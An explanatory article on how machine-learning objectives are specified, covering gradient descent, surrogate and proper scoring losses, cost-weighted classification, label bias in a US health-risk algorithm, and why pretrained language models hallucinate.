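# Objective functions and learned objectives: how designers specify what machine-learning systems optimise

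## How a system is trained against a score

In machine learning, an objective function is a formula that scores a system's behaviour with a single number, and training adjusts the system to raise or lower that number as far as the designers can. The number might be the average error of a weather forecast, the probability a language model gave to the next word of a text, or the points a program scored in a game. Designers have to choose the formula because a computer cannot act on a goal such as "keep the junk out of my inbox" until someone expresses it mathematically. The formula they choose is usually a stand-in for what they want.

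For most of the field's history, designers wrote the scoring formula by hand and kept it fixed during training. Now they often fit the formula itself to data, such as people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Training works in much the same way in both cases, and a model with one adjustable number is enough to show how.

### One weight, one example

Training starts with data, which here means a set of examples that each pair an input x with the right answer y. A model is a formula that maps inputs to predictions, and its adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights. For example, the model "prediction = w × x" has one weight, w. If w starts at 0 and the first example is x = 1, y = 2, the model predicts 0 instead of 2.

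A loss measures how bad a model's prediction is. Suppose a model predicts wx, where x = 1 and w starts at 0, and the correct answer is y = 2. The squared-error loss is (wx − y)² = 4. The gradient is the slope of the loss as w changes, 2x(wx − y), which equals −4 at w = 0. A negative slope means that raising w slightly lowers the loss. Gradient descent updates each parameter by subtracting its slope times a small number called the step size. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 0 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.4, and the loss falls to (0.4 − 2)² = 2.56.

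At the next step, the gradient is −3.2, so w moves to 0.72 and the loss drops to about 1.64. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 2, so after ten steps w is about 1.79 and the loss is below 0.05. The step size matters a good deal. With a step size of 1.0, the first step moves w to 4, where the loss is 4 again, the second moves it back to 0, and w keeps alternating between those two values.

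Real training averages the loss over many examples. MIT's *Introduction to Learning* uses the case of predicting the number of people at a beach from the temperature, with two parameters, a slope and an intercept, and there calculus gives the best line in one go. Neural networks have no such shortcut. They can have billions of parameters, the gradient has one entry for each, and all anyone can do is keep taking steps. The University of Toronto's *Gradient Descent* handout warns that the method guarantees only a local minimum, a point lower than its immediate surroundings, and even that only in the limit of infinite computing time. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* has a small example: the function x·cos(πx), between −1 and 2, has a shallow dip near −0.3 and a much deeper one near 1.1. A search that starts at 0 slides into the shallow one and stays there. (In practice,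 the chapter adds, such imperfect solutions are often still very useful.)

The choice of loss also determines what counts as the best answer. Suppose three examples share the input x = 1 and have answers 2, 2 and 8. Squared error is lowest at a prediction of 4, the mean, while absolute error is lowest at 2, the median. In *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, Raymond (2025) trained identical networks on one simple prediction task with five standard losses and got a different final curve from each.

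### Training data and new data

With enough steps the one-weight model reaches w = 2 and a loss of zero, but this doesn't show that it has learned the rule. The rule might be y = 2x or y = x + 1. Both fit the training example, because both give 2 when x is 1, but at x = 3 they give 6 and 4.

*Learning Issues*, another textbook chapter, gives an extreme example of this with two imaginary learners, P and N, that sort things into positive and negative. P labels everything positive except the negative examples it has seen, and N labels everything negative except the positive examples it has seen. Both score perfectly on the training data, and they disagree about everything else. So people judge a model on a test set, made up of examples it did not train on. If the system will run in the future, the test set should also come from a later period than the training data. In *Rules of Machine Learning*,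 a guide to practice at Google, Zinkevich tells engineers who train on data up to January 5th to test on data from January 6th and after. Even this is only an approximation of performance on cases that have not come up yet, which is what people care about.

A working system can also spoil its own training data. A spam filter hides the messages it blocks, so users can't report which ones it blocked by mistake. Zinkevich suggests letting a random 1% of mail through unfiltered and training on that sample, which provides clean examples. A filter that would have stopped 75% of spam still stops at least 74%.

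Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use a standard decomposition to list the ways a trained model can fall short of its own objective on real-world data. If the true rule is y = x + 1, the toy model shows all three kinds of shortfall. No value of w makes wx equal to x + 1 everywhere (approximation error), one example could not have revealed the rule (estimation error), and after ten steps w is 1.79, short of the 2 that would fit that example (optimisation error). Maier and colleagues conclude that trained models almost surely never satisfy their objective exactly. That seems right, but a spam filter slightly above the lowest possible loss may still work well, so the size of the shortfall and the inputs it affects matter more than whether there is one.

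### Probabilities and the logarithmic loss

Many models output probabilities instead of a single guess. A spam filter might give a message a 0.9 chance of being spam and a 0.1 chance of being legitimate. Designers usually grade such forecasts with the logarithmic loss, also called cross-entropy. This is the average of −ln p over the examples, where p is the probability the model gave to what occurred.

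The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the filter gave to the correct answer. Suppose the filter gives a message a 90% chance of being spam. If the message is spam, p is 0.9 and the loss is about 0.11. If it is legitimate, p is 0.1 and the loss is about 2.3. A prediction of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 in either case. A filter that is 99.9% sure and wrong has a loss of 6.9, and the loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. In an MIT example with more than two options, a model gives the correct label for a photo of a guitarfish a probability of 40%, so the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

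The score uses a logarithm because the probabilities of independent events multiply. If a filter gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to the true labels of three messages, it gave the whole batch 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so lowering the average of −ln p is the same as raising the probability the model assigned to all the data. This average also has a smooth slope, unlike accuracy, which is the share of right answers.

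### Goal, metric, objective, update

People confuse four things when they talk about what a system "optimises", and the spam filter is a useful example for distinguishing them.

The intended goal is what the designers want from the system, whether or not any formula captures it. Here it is roughly that people see the mail they want, waste little time on junk, and never lose a job offer. A metric is a score that people use to judge or choose systems. Google's *improving text classification* (2023) gives two for Gmail, where a new text-processing component raised the spam detection rate by 38% over the baseline and cut the false positive rate, the share of legitimate mail wrongly caught, by 19.4%. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower, such as the logarithmic loss averaged over messages that people have labelled. The update is the only one of the four that changes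 the model directly. It is the arithmetic applied to the parameters, which in the toy case is "subtract 0.1 times the gradient from w".

A system can score well on its metrics and still produce a bad outcome. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000), Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues tested a filter that estimates probabilities by counting words, using 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. One version caught 73.8% of the spam, and 99.43% of what it blocked was spam. It missed about 126 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. If the filter deletes what it blocks, and losing a legitimate message counts as much as missing 999 spam messages, the total loss is 2 × 999 + 126 = 2,124. With no filter, the loss is only 481. A more cautious version caught only about 64% of the spam but blocked nothing legitimate, so its loss was well below 481.

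If the filter only flags suspicious mail, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the first version's total weighted error is 128, against 481 with no filter, so it is worth having. Only the use of the output has changed; the model and its errors are the same. A companion study, *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* by Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, sets out how the blocking rule should depend on the use. Suppose wrongly blocking a legitimate message is λ times as bad as missing a spam. Blocking a message with spam probability p then has an expected harm of λ(1 − p), and letting it through has an expected harm of p, so blocking is better only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With λ at 999 for deleting the message, 9 for returning it to its sender, and 1 for flagging it, the thresholds are 0.999, 0.9 and 0.5. The logarithmic loss does not include λ, so the designers have to supply it from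 their understanding of the goal.

The objective can improve while a metric that people care about gets worse. In a story Zinkevich uses as an illustration, an engineer adds a feature to a model that predicts app installs. The logarithmic loss drops and the install rate rises in a live test, but daily active users fall by 5%, and the team decides not to launch. Zinkevich advises choosing an objective that is easy to measure and is a proxy for the "true" one. Often there is no true objective, because team members do not agree on it. Accurate predictions can also come too late to help. In an invented case from Google's *Measuring success*, a model predicts with 95% quality which customers will leave, but more of them leave, possibly for this reason.

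Designers choose the update rule, or optimiser, separately from the objective. Some optimisers follow the raw gradient, while others rescale it first, for instance by multiplying it by a matrix. A neural network's loss has many low points, and *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of optimiser affects which solution training finds as well as how fast it gets there.

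In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast the next day's volatility of large American stocks. They varied the optimiser but kept the starting weights, the data and the order of the data the same. In eleven of twelve comparisons, models trained with different optimisers ended up 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than repeated runs of either optimiser alone. Their predictions differed by 5 to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. Stock volatility is hard to predict because it is noisy (a simple linear model beat every network in the study), and noise allows many different functions to score about equally well. The effect may be smaller where the data determine the answer more precisely. Still, two teams can use the same objective and report the same test loss, yet produce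 models that behave differently.

### Loss, cost, objective

The terminology is inconsistent. In their textbook *Deep Learning*, as quoted in a Stack Exchange answer, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville use "cost function", "loss function" and "error function" interchangeably for an objective to be minimised, and note that some other authors give the terms special meanings. Raschka, in *What is the difference between a cost function and a loss function*, also treats cost and loss as synonyms, with "objective" as the wider term. David, in *Loss and Cost Functions*, distinguishes the two, using "loss" for one example and "cost" for the whole dataset.

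From here on, "objective function" or "objective" means the quantity that training is set up to raise or lower. A "loss" is an objective to be lowered, usually computed for each example and then averaged. The choice between raising and lowering is only a convention, since flipping the sign of a loss turns it into something to maximise. "Cost" has its everyday meaning.

A system that acts chooses its actions or outputs using a policy, a rule that is usually a neural network. A reward is the numerical grade for what happened at one step. A system that learns from rewards usually has to gather its own data by acting.

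The description above does not specify what an objective grades. It fits logarithmic loss on labelled mail, logarithmic loss on the next word of a text, and reward in a game, which push systems towards quite different things. It also assumes that the formula stays fixed while the model changes, but designers can fit the objective itself to data.

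## Classification: accuracy and the losses that stand in for it

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. The obvious measure of its performance is accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. The corresponding loss is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. A classifier that gets 92 of 100 cases right has an accuracy of 92% and an average zero-one loss of 0.08.

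Accuracy is the figure people usually quote, including for language models tested on multiple-choice questions. But engineers hardly ever train a neural network on it, because gradient descent cannot optimise it directly.

### Why accuracy gives no slope

A spam filter with one weight, w, computes the probability of spam as 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) and blocks a message when this exceeds 0.5. A spam message arrives with x = 1 while w is −0.3. The filter gives it a 43% chance of being spam and lets it through, so the zero-one loss is 1. Raising w to −0.2 lifts the probability to 45%, but the message still gets through and the loss is still 1. The loss stays at 1 until w passes 0, where it jumps down to 0. Its slope is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at the jump. Because the slope at w = −0.3 is zero, gradient descent never changes w.

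More data doesn't fix this. Averaged over ten thousand messages, the zero-one loss still changes only in small steps and is flat between them. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) gives this as the reason common learning algorithms minimise a different loss.

The logarithmic loss does have a slope here. The loss falls from 0.85 at w = −0.3 to 0.80 at w = −0.2, and its slope at the starting point, w = −0.3, is −0.57. One gradient descent step with a step size of 1 moves w to 0.27, and the filter now blocks the message.

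A surrogate loss is one that designers train on in place of the loss they care about, which *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) calls the target. Here the target is the zero-one loss. Raymond observes that designers usually pick a surrogate from a small stock of handcrafted functions. With two classes, the model typically gives each input a score and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The margin, m, is the size of the score, counted as positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), falls smoothly as the margin grows and is the logarithmic loss in different notation. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), falls in a straight line until it reaches zero at m = 1, so cases that the model gets right by a margin of 1 or more no longer affect training.

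Lowering a surrogate doesn't necessarily lower the error rate. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* restates a theorem about convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) surrogates: driving one to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum if and only if the surrogate has a well-defined, negative slope at m = 0. The logistic loss, with a slope of −0.5, and the hinge loss, with a slope of −1, both meet this condition. The loss max(0, −m) doesn't, because it has a kink at m = 0. A model could reduce it to zero by giving every input a score of 0, without distinguishing between the classes.

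The theorem assumes that the model can represent any function, but real models can't. Suppose the one-weight filter has to fit three spam messages with x = 1 and one legitimate message with x = 10. Any positive w blocks all four and so makes one mistake. The logarithmic loss is lowest at a w of about −0.16, where the filter lets all four through and makes three mistakes. This is because a positive w makes the filter confidently wrong about the message with x = 10, and the loss on that message outweighs the loss on the other three. Adding an intercept would let the filter get all four right and remove the conflict between the loss and accuracy. *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) makes the general point that minimising a surrogate often yields the best classifier, but that this depends heavily on which models are available.

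Researchers are still designing surrogates. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) proves that, for a new family of smooth losses, a model's excess error (its error rate minus the best available) is no larger than its excess surrogate loss. The corresponding guarantee for the squared hinge loss involves a square root, so an excess loss of 0.01 limits the excess error only to about 0.1. *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections* (2026) tries to build a version of the zero-one loss with a usable slope.

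### Scoring the probabilities

Unlike accuracy, the logarithmic loss also depends on how much probability the model gives the right class when its answer is correct. Accuracy treats probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 the same, but the losses are 0.673 and 0.010. With two classes, raising the probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a wrong answer into a right one but lowers the loss only from 0.713 to 0.673.

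The two scores can therefore rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A gives the right class a probability of 0.51 in all of 100 cases, while model B gives it 0.99 in 90 cases and 0.40 in the other ten. A has perfect accuracy and a loss of 0.673, while B has 90% accuracy and a loss of about 0.10. Someone who only needs the labels should choose A, but someone who has to decide which cases to send to a specialist would probably prefer B, because A's probabilities are the same for every case.

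The technical name for what the logarithmic loss does here is strictly proper scoring. A scoring rule is strictly proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected loss, and every other statement does worse. With two classes this takes only a few lines to check. Let q be the true frequency of the positive class among cases that look alike, and p the probability that the model states. The expected logarithmic loss is

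L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope of the expected loss with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). This is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected loss has a single minimum, at p = q. If q is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.611, while 0.5 gives 0.693 and 0.9 gives 0.765. An overconfident 0.99 gives 1.389, more than twice the minimum.

Squared error is also strictly proper, but many reasonable-looking losses aren't. With absolute error, stating p gives an average loss of q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. When q is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives a loss of 0.42 and stating 1 gives only 0.30, so training pushes the model towards exaggerated probabilities. The zero-one loss is the same for every p above 0.5, because each leads to the same prediction.

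A model is calibrated if, for example, events to which it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Training with a strictly proper loss encourages calibration, though the trained network may still be miscalibrated. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If half of a clinic's patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 50% probability is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. Its logarithmic loss is 0.693. If it learned to split the patients into two equal groups with true risks of 20% and 80%, and gave those probabilities, it would still be calibrated and its loss would fall to 0.500. The logarithmic loss therefore rewards both calibration and separating high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

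### Bringing in the costs of errors

After training, designers can use a decision threshold to account for how bad each kind of mistake is, as with the cut-offs for deleting and flagging spam. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the same calculation puts the threshold at a 1% probability of pneumonia, so a doctor should act even when the probability is only 2%. With more than two classes there is no single cut-off, and the rule is to pick the class with the lowest expected harm.

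The other route is to weight the errors during training, by multiplying the loss on every pneumonia case by 99. The weighted loss is lowest when the model outputs an inflated probability, 99q / (99q + 1 − q), instead of the true probability q. A true 1% becomes 50%, 10% becomes 92%, and 50% becomes 99%. A cut-off of 50% on the inflated probabilities is the same as a cut-off of 1% on the true ones, so in theory both routes lead to identical decisions.

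Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested whether they do in practice. They trained a 121-layer network on 91,324 single-label chest X-rays from a public collection, and fine-tuned an image transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small pictures. In most runs they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. They trained one set of networks on the weighted loss and another on the ordinary logarithmic loss, then inflated the second set's probabilities with the formula above, extended to many classes. They trained each version five times and graded both on new images with the weighted loss. They also computed a "classification utility", which credits each right answer with the weight of its class.

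| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
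| All X-ray classes, weighted by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Training on the weighted loss always gave a worse weighted loss than training on the unweighted loss and then adjusting the probabilities. The gap was 7% for pneumonia, 1.4% for infiltration, 15% for maple trees and 27% for cats (where both losses were tiny). Except for infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs beat the best of the five weighted ones. The adjusted approach had a smaller effect on decisions, raising utility by about 6% for pneumonia and not at all for two of the other diseases. The adjustment is essential, because without it the unweighted pneumonia probabilities did worse on the weighted loss than those from weighted training.

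Autor and colleagues explain this by separating the incentive a loss gives a model to choose an output, given what it has learned, from the incentive to learn more. Weighting gets the choice right but can weaken the incentive to learn. In the clinic example, splitting the patients into groups with 20% and 80% chances of disease lowers the unweighted loss by 0.193. If the disease is weighted 99 to 1, with the average weight kept at 1, the model's best output before the split is 99% for everyone. After the split, the best outputs are still close to that, at about 96% and 99.7%, and the loss falls by only 0.008. A clinic that treats everyone above 1% has no use for this distinction, but a network may have to learn rough distinctions like it before it can learn the finer ones that affect treatment.

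The measurements are more convincing than the explanation. Autor and colleagues note that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and many of the true probabilities must be close to zero, because pneumonia made up only 0.3% of the training images. Another possible explanation is that weighting made training noisy by giving so much weight to roughly 200 pneumonia images. Statisticians have long known that unweighted estimates can be more precise. Autor and colleagues reply that the unweighted model would then have won even without the adjustment, which it didn't. But unadjusted probabilities estimate a different quantity, so they would do badly on the weighted loss under either explanation.

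It is also unclear how far the result extends. It covers two applications, mostly one extreme cost ratio, and problems with many classes. Three of the four authors had earlier found only small effects when the only classes were pneumonia and no pneumonia. The older literature on cost-sensitive learning, as Autor and colleagues summarise it, mostly expected the two approaches to perform about equally well. Elkan conjectured in 2001 that putting costs into training might make little difference, and Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded in 2022 that using the costs when making the decision matters most.

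Other researchers argue for building the decision into training. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, point out that the usual losses ignore how a prediction will be used. Suppose two routes take 30 and 32 minutes. Squared error strongly favours a model that predicts 32 and 31 minutes over one that predicts 40 and 45, even though the first model picks the slower route and the second picks the faster one. Their decision loss measures how much worse the chosen route is than the best one, which is 2 minutes for the first model and 0 for the second. This loss can be intractable to minimise directly, as *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (2019) explains, so it also needs a surrogate. *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method with Dependent Data* (2024) describes the experimental results on shortest-path and portfolio problems as promising.

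These findings don't necessarily conflict. A simple model that can't fit everything will make errors, and a loss that reflects the decision can shift them to where they do less harm. A large network that can estimate the probabilities well benefits less from this. For a flexible classifier with a strictly proper loss, training without the costs and adding them afterwards looks like the better default, but trying both and comparing them on held-out data takes little effort.

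### Choosing the label

Even with a good loss and the right threshold, a classifier or risk model predicts only what its designers recorded as the answer. The choice of what to record can matter more than the choice of loss. The best-known example comes from American health care.

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they buy software that predicts risk to find these patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined one widely used product with records from a large hospital, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their predicted risk was above the 97th percentile. The software's makers had left race out of the inputs. The label, the quantity the software learned to predict, was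 the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The algorithm predicted spending well for both Black and White patients. Among the top 5% of patients by predicted risk, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of predicted risk, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. This is because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care, worse treatment by the health system and lower trust in it. They then simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

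To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three models on the same inputs in the same way. With total cost as the label, the top 3% of patients accounted for 16.5% of all spending and 10.5% of active chronic conditions, and 14.1% of them were Black. With the number of active chronic conditions as the label, the top 3% accounted for 12.1% of spending and 14.8% of conditions, and 26.7% were Black. The third label, avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, produced a group that was 21.0% Black. The models predicted their own labels fairly similarly well, so a check of predictive performance alone would have missed these differences. The doctors who made the final enrolment decisions corrected little of the difference. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of predicted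 risk.

Predicting the label more accurately doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the records that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 inputs, and another from 128 that described only current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, at every programme size, and it enrolled more Black patients. Past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects access to care, which is unrelated to need. Extra inputs generally help when a label differs from the truth only by random noise, but they can do harm when the errors are systematic.

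The replacement label is also flawed, because a count of chronic conditions includes only those that have been diagnosed, so poor access to care can lower it too. Obermeyer and colleagues partly addressed this with laboratory results, which also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same risk score, on measures including blood sugar and kidney function. Another problem is that the programme aims to help the patients who would benefit most, and a patient's level of need only approximates that benefit. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validity checks would have approved cost as a label, because it is reliable and well measured. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method that used the records of 1,024 patients to identify the less biased label, but someone still has to propose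 the candidate labels.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal risk scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than its White patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. New York regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the product, to show that it was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The company replied, correctly, that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", and the researchers had said much the same.

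US rules now cover such tools, but they focus on the inputs. A 2024 federal regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, bans discrimination through the use of these tools in health programmes. It also requires providers to keep looking for tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other traits, and then to try to reduce the risk of discrimination, as the law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes. A court struck down other parts of the regulation in October 2025, but this part remains in force (Federal Register, 2026). The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used age and sex as inputs, so this requirement would probably apply to it. A tool with none of the listed traits among its inputs could use the same cost label and fall outside the requirement, though the general ban would still apply.

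## Language modelling: matching the distribution of text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are units from a fixed list of common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of documents, a stage they call pretraining. They use the same logarithmic loss as for a spam filter, with tokens as the classes. Nobody has to label the examples, because the documents already contain the token that comes next.

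### From one token to a whole text

A model that predicts only the next token still gives a probability to any whole text, by the chain rule of probability:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.05 as the first word, "cat" 0.01 after "the", and "sat" 0.1 after "the cat". It then gives the phrase a probability of 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005. The loss on the phrase is −ln 0.00005, or 9.90, which averages 3.30 per token. This factorisation is exact for any distribution over texts, so working one token at a time doesn't limit what a model can express.

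### The best possible model copies its data

In an invented example, the words "The capital of Australia is" continue in the training documents with "Canberra" 70% of the time, "Sydney" 20% and "Melbourne" 10%. Only the first is true. Call these frequencies p and the model's probabilities q. Since ln(p/q) = ln p − ln q, the expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

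The first part is the entropy of the data. It depends only on how varied the text is, so no model can reduce it. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Because ln x is at most x − 1, Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σq − Σp, which is never above zero. The KL divergence is −Σ p ln(q/p), so it is never negative. This extends the earlier result on strictly proper scoring from two classes to any number.

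| Canberra / Sydney / Melbourne | Expected loss (nats) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 33⅓% each | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| 98% / 1% / 1% | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| 80% / 20% / 0% | infinite | infinite |

A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. The models in the first and third rows have the same top guess, "Canberra", so they are right equally often. The third is closer to the truth about Australia, but its loss is higher than that of a model that gives the three cities equal probability.

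KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. For the 98% model, it is 0.28 when measured from model to data, instead of 0.59. In the direction that pretraining uses, leaving out something that occurs in the data can raise the divergence without limit, as the last row shows. Adding continuations that never occur raises it much less. If a model puts a tenth of its probability on such continuations and divides the rest in the right proportions, its divergence is only −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats.

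A model that minimises the loss therefore repeats the errors in its data as often as they occur there. If people sample from it, it will name Sydney as the capital one time in five. Always taking the most probable token avoids this, but a misconception that appears 60% of the time in the data would then appear every time in the output. The frequencies also depend on all the earlier text. "Sydney" probably follows less often in a geography textbook than in a careless forum post, and the ideal model reproduces both rates.

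Real models don't reach the minimum, but some researchers treat them as close enough that their output can substitute for their training data. In *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace*, Kim, de Wynter and colleagues (2026) wanted to fine-tune Llama 2 7B without erasing what it had learned in pretraining. They needed a sample of its pretraining text, so they had the model generate one.

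### What the loss leaves out

In pretraining, the model predicts each token after the real preceding text, a practice called teacher forcing. When it writes for a user, it continues from its own output. This difference wouldn't matter for a perfect predictor, since by the chain rule its texts would have the same distribution as the data. An imperfect model may write an odd phrase early on and then have to continue from a context that rarely occurs in real documents, and the pretraining loss doesn't measure how well it recovers.

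The loss also gives no credit for near misses. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this by rewriting the loss as a reward. The reward for picking the token in the document is 1 divided by the probability the model gave that token, and the reward for picking any other token is 0. If the document has "sofa", then "couch" and "carburettor" both get 0. The model learns to give "couch" some probability only from other documents that use it.

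Wu and colleagues also changed the reward in models of up to 20 billion parameters, so that the models put more probability on the real token. This shifts the optimum away from the data's exact frequencies and towards the most common continuations. The models' ordinary predictive scores were about the same, but those with more concentrated probabilities did better after later training on mathematics problems. Matching the frequencies exactly may therefore not be the best preparation for later training.

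The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. In a list of quiz questions, "What is the capital of France?" is followed by another question, so a model that continues with a question can have a lower loss on that text than one that answers.

### Why a well-fitted model makes things up

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Some hallucinations come from errors in the training documents. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that pretraining would produce others even if the documents contained no errors.

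Such a proof has to account for models that never make errors. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), lists three. The first matches the distribution of text perfectly, but would need a prohibitive amount of data. Another recites training documents, and the third outputs only "I don't know". Both of these fit new text badly.

The proof turns writing into classification. Take a test in which half the items are valid responses, drawn at their natural frequency, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can sort them: count a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid responses, then

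error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that lies above it. With many prompts, the bound uses the largest |V| and the smallest |E| of any prompt.

The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Each error above it adds at least 1/|E| to the model's error rate but only 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, which gives the factor of 2. Below the threshold, the misclassified items are valid responses to which the model gives too little probability. A calibrated model puts as much of its output below the threshold as the data do. Valid responses make up at most |V|/|E| of that output, so the rest are errors.

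For example, suppose a model has to complete "Mia's birthday is", the date was not in its training data, and it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the test classifies every date as an error. That is wrong only for the true date, but the true date makes up half the test cases, so the misclassification rate is 0.5. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

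A model that outputs "I don't know" where real documents would give a date makes no errors. The theorem still holds, because δ is now 1 and the bound drops below zero. So calibration is the assumption that matters most, and Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect it after pretraining. They show that δ equals the size of the loss's slope as one scales up the probability of everything above the threshold. If that slope weren't zero, gradient descent could lower the loss by rescaling those probabilities. They expect poor calibration in models whose later training has removed hallucinations.

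Their best-known result concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Let s be the share of N training examples that state a fact found in no other example. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is again the smallest number of possible wrong answers. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues conclude, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms matter unless N is very large. For a calibrated model and 100 million examples, the guaranteed minimum is 18%. For a million it is about 8%, and for ten thousand the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

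The theorem doesn't depend on models forgetting what they have seen only once. It uses Alan Turing's estimate of how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthday mentions so far concern people mentioned only once, then about a fifth of future mentions will probably concern someone new. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a calibrated model that nearly attains the bound. This model memorises every date in its training data and errs only on people who don't appear in it.

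The setting also assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, with one way to write it. The questions people ask are assumed to have the same distribution as those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that dropping some of these assumptions, for example by allowing errors in the data, would lead to even more hallucination. Cleaning the data or adding examples of "I don't know" isn't enough either, because a calibrated model produces that answer only about as often as it appears in the training data.

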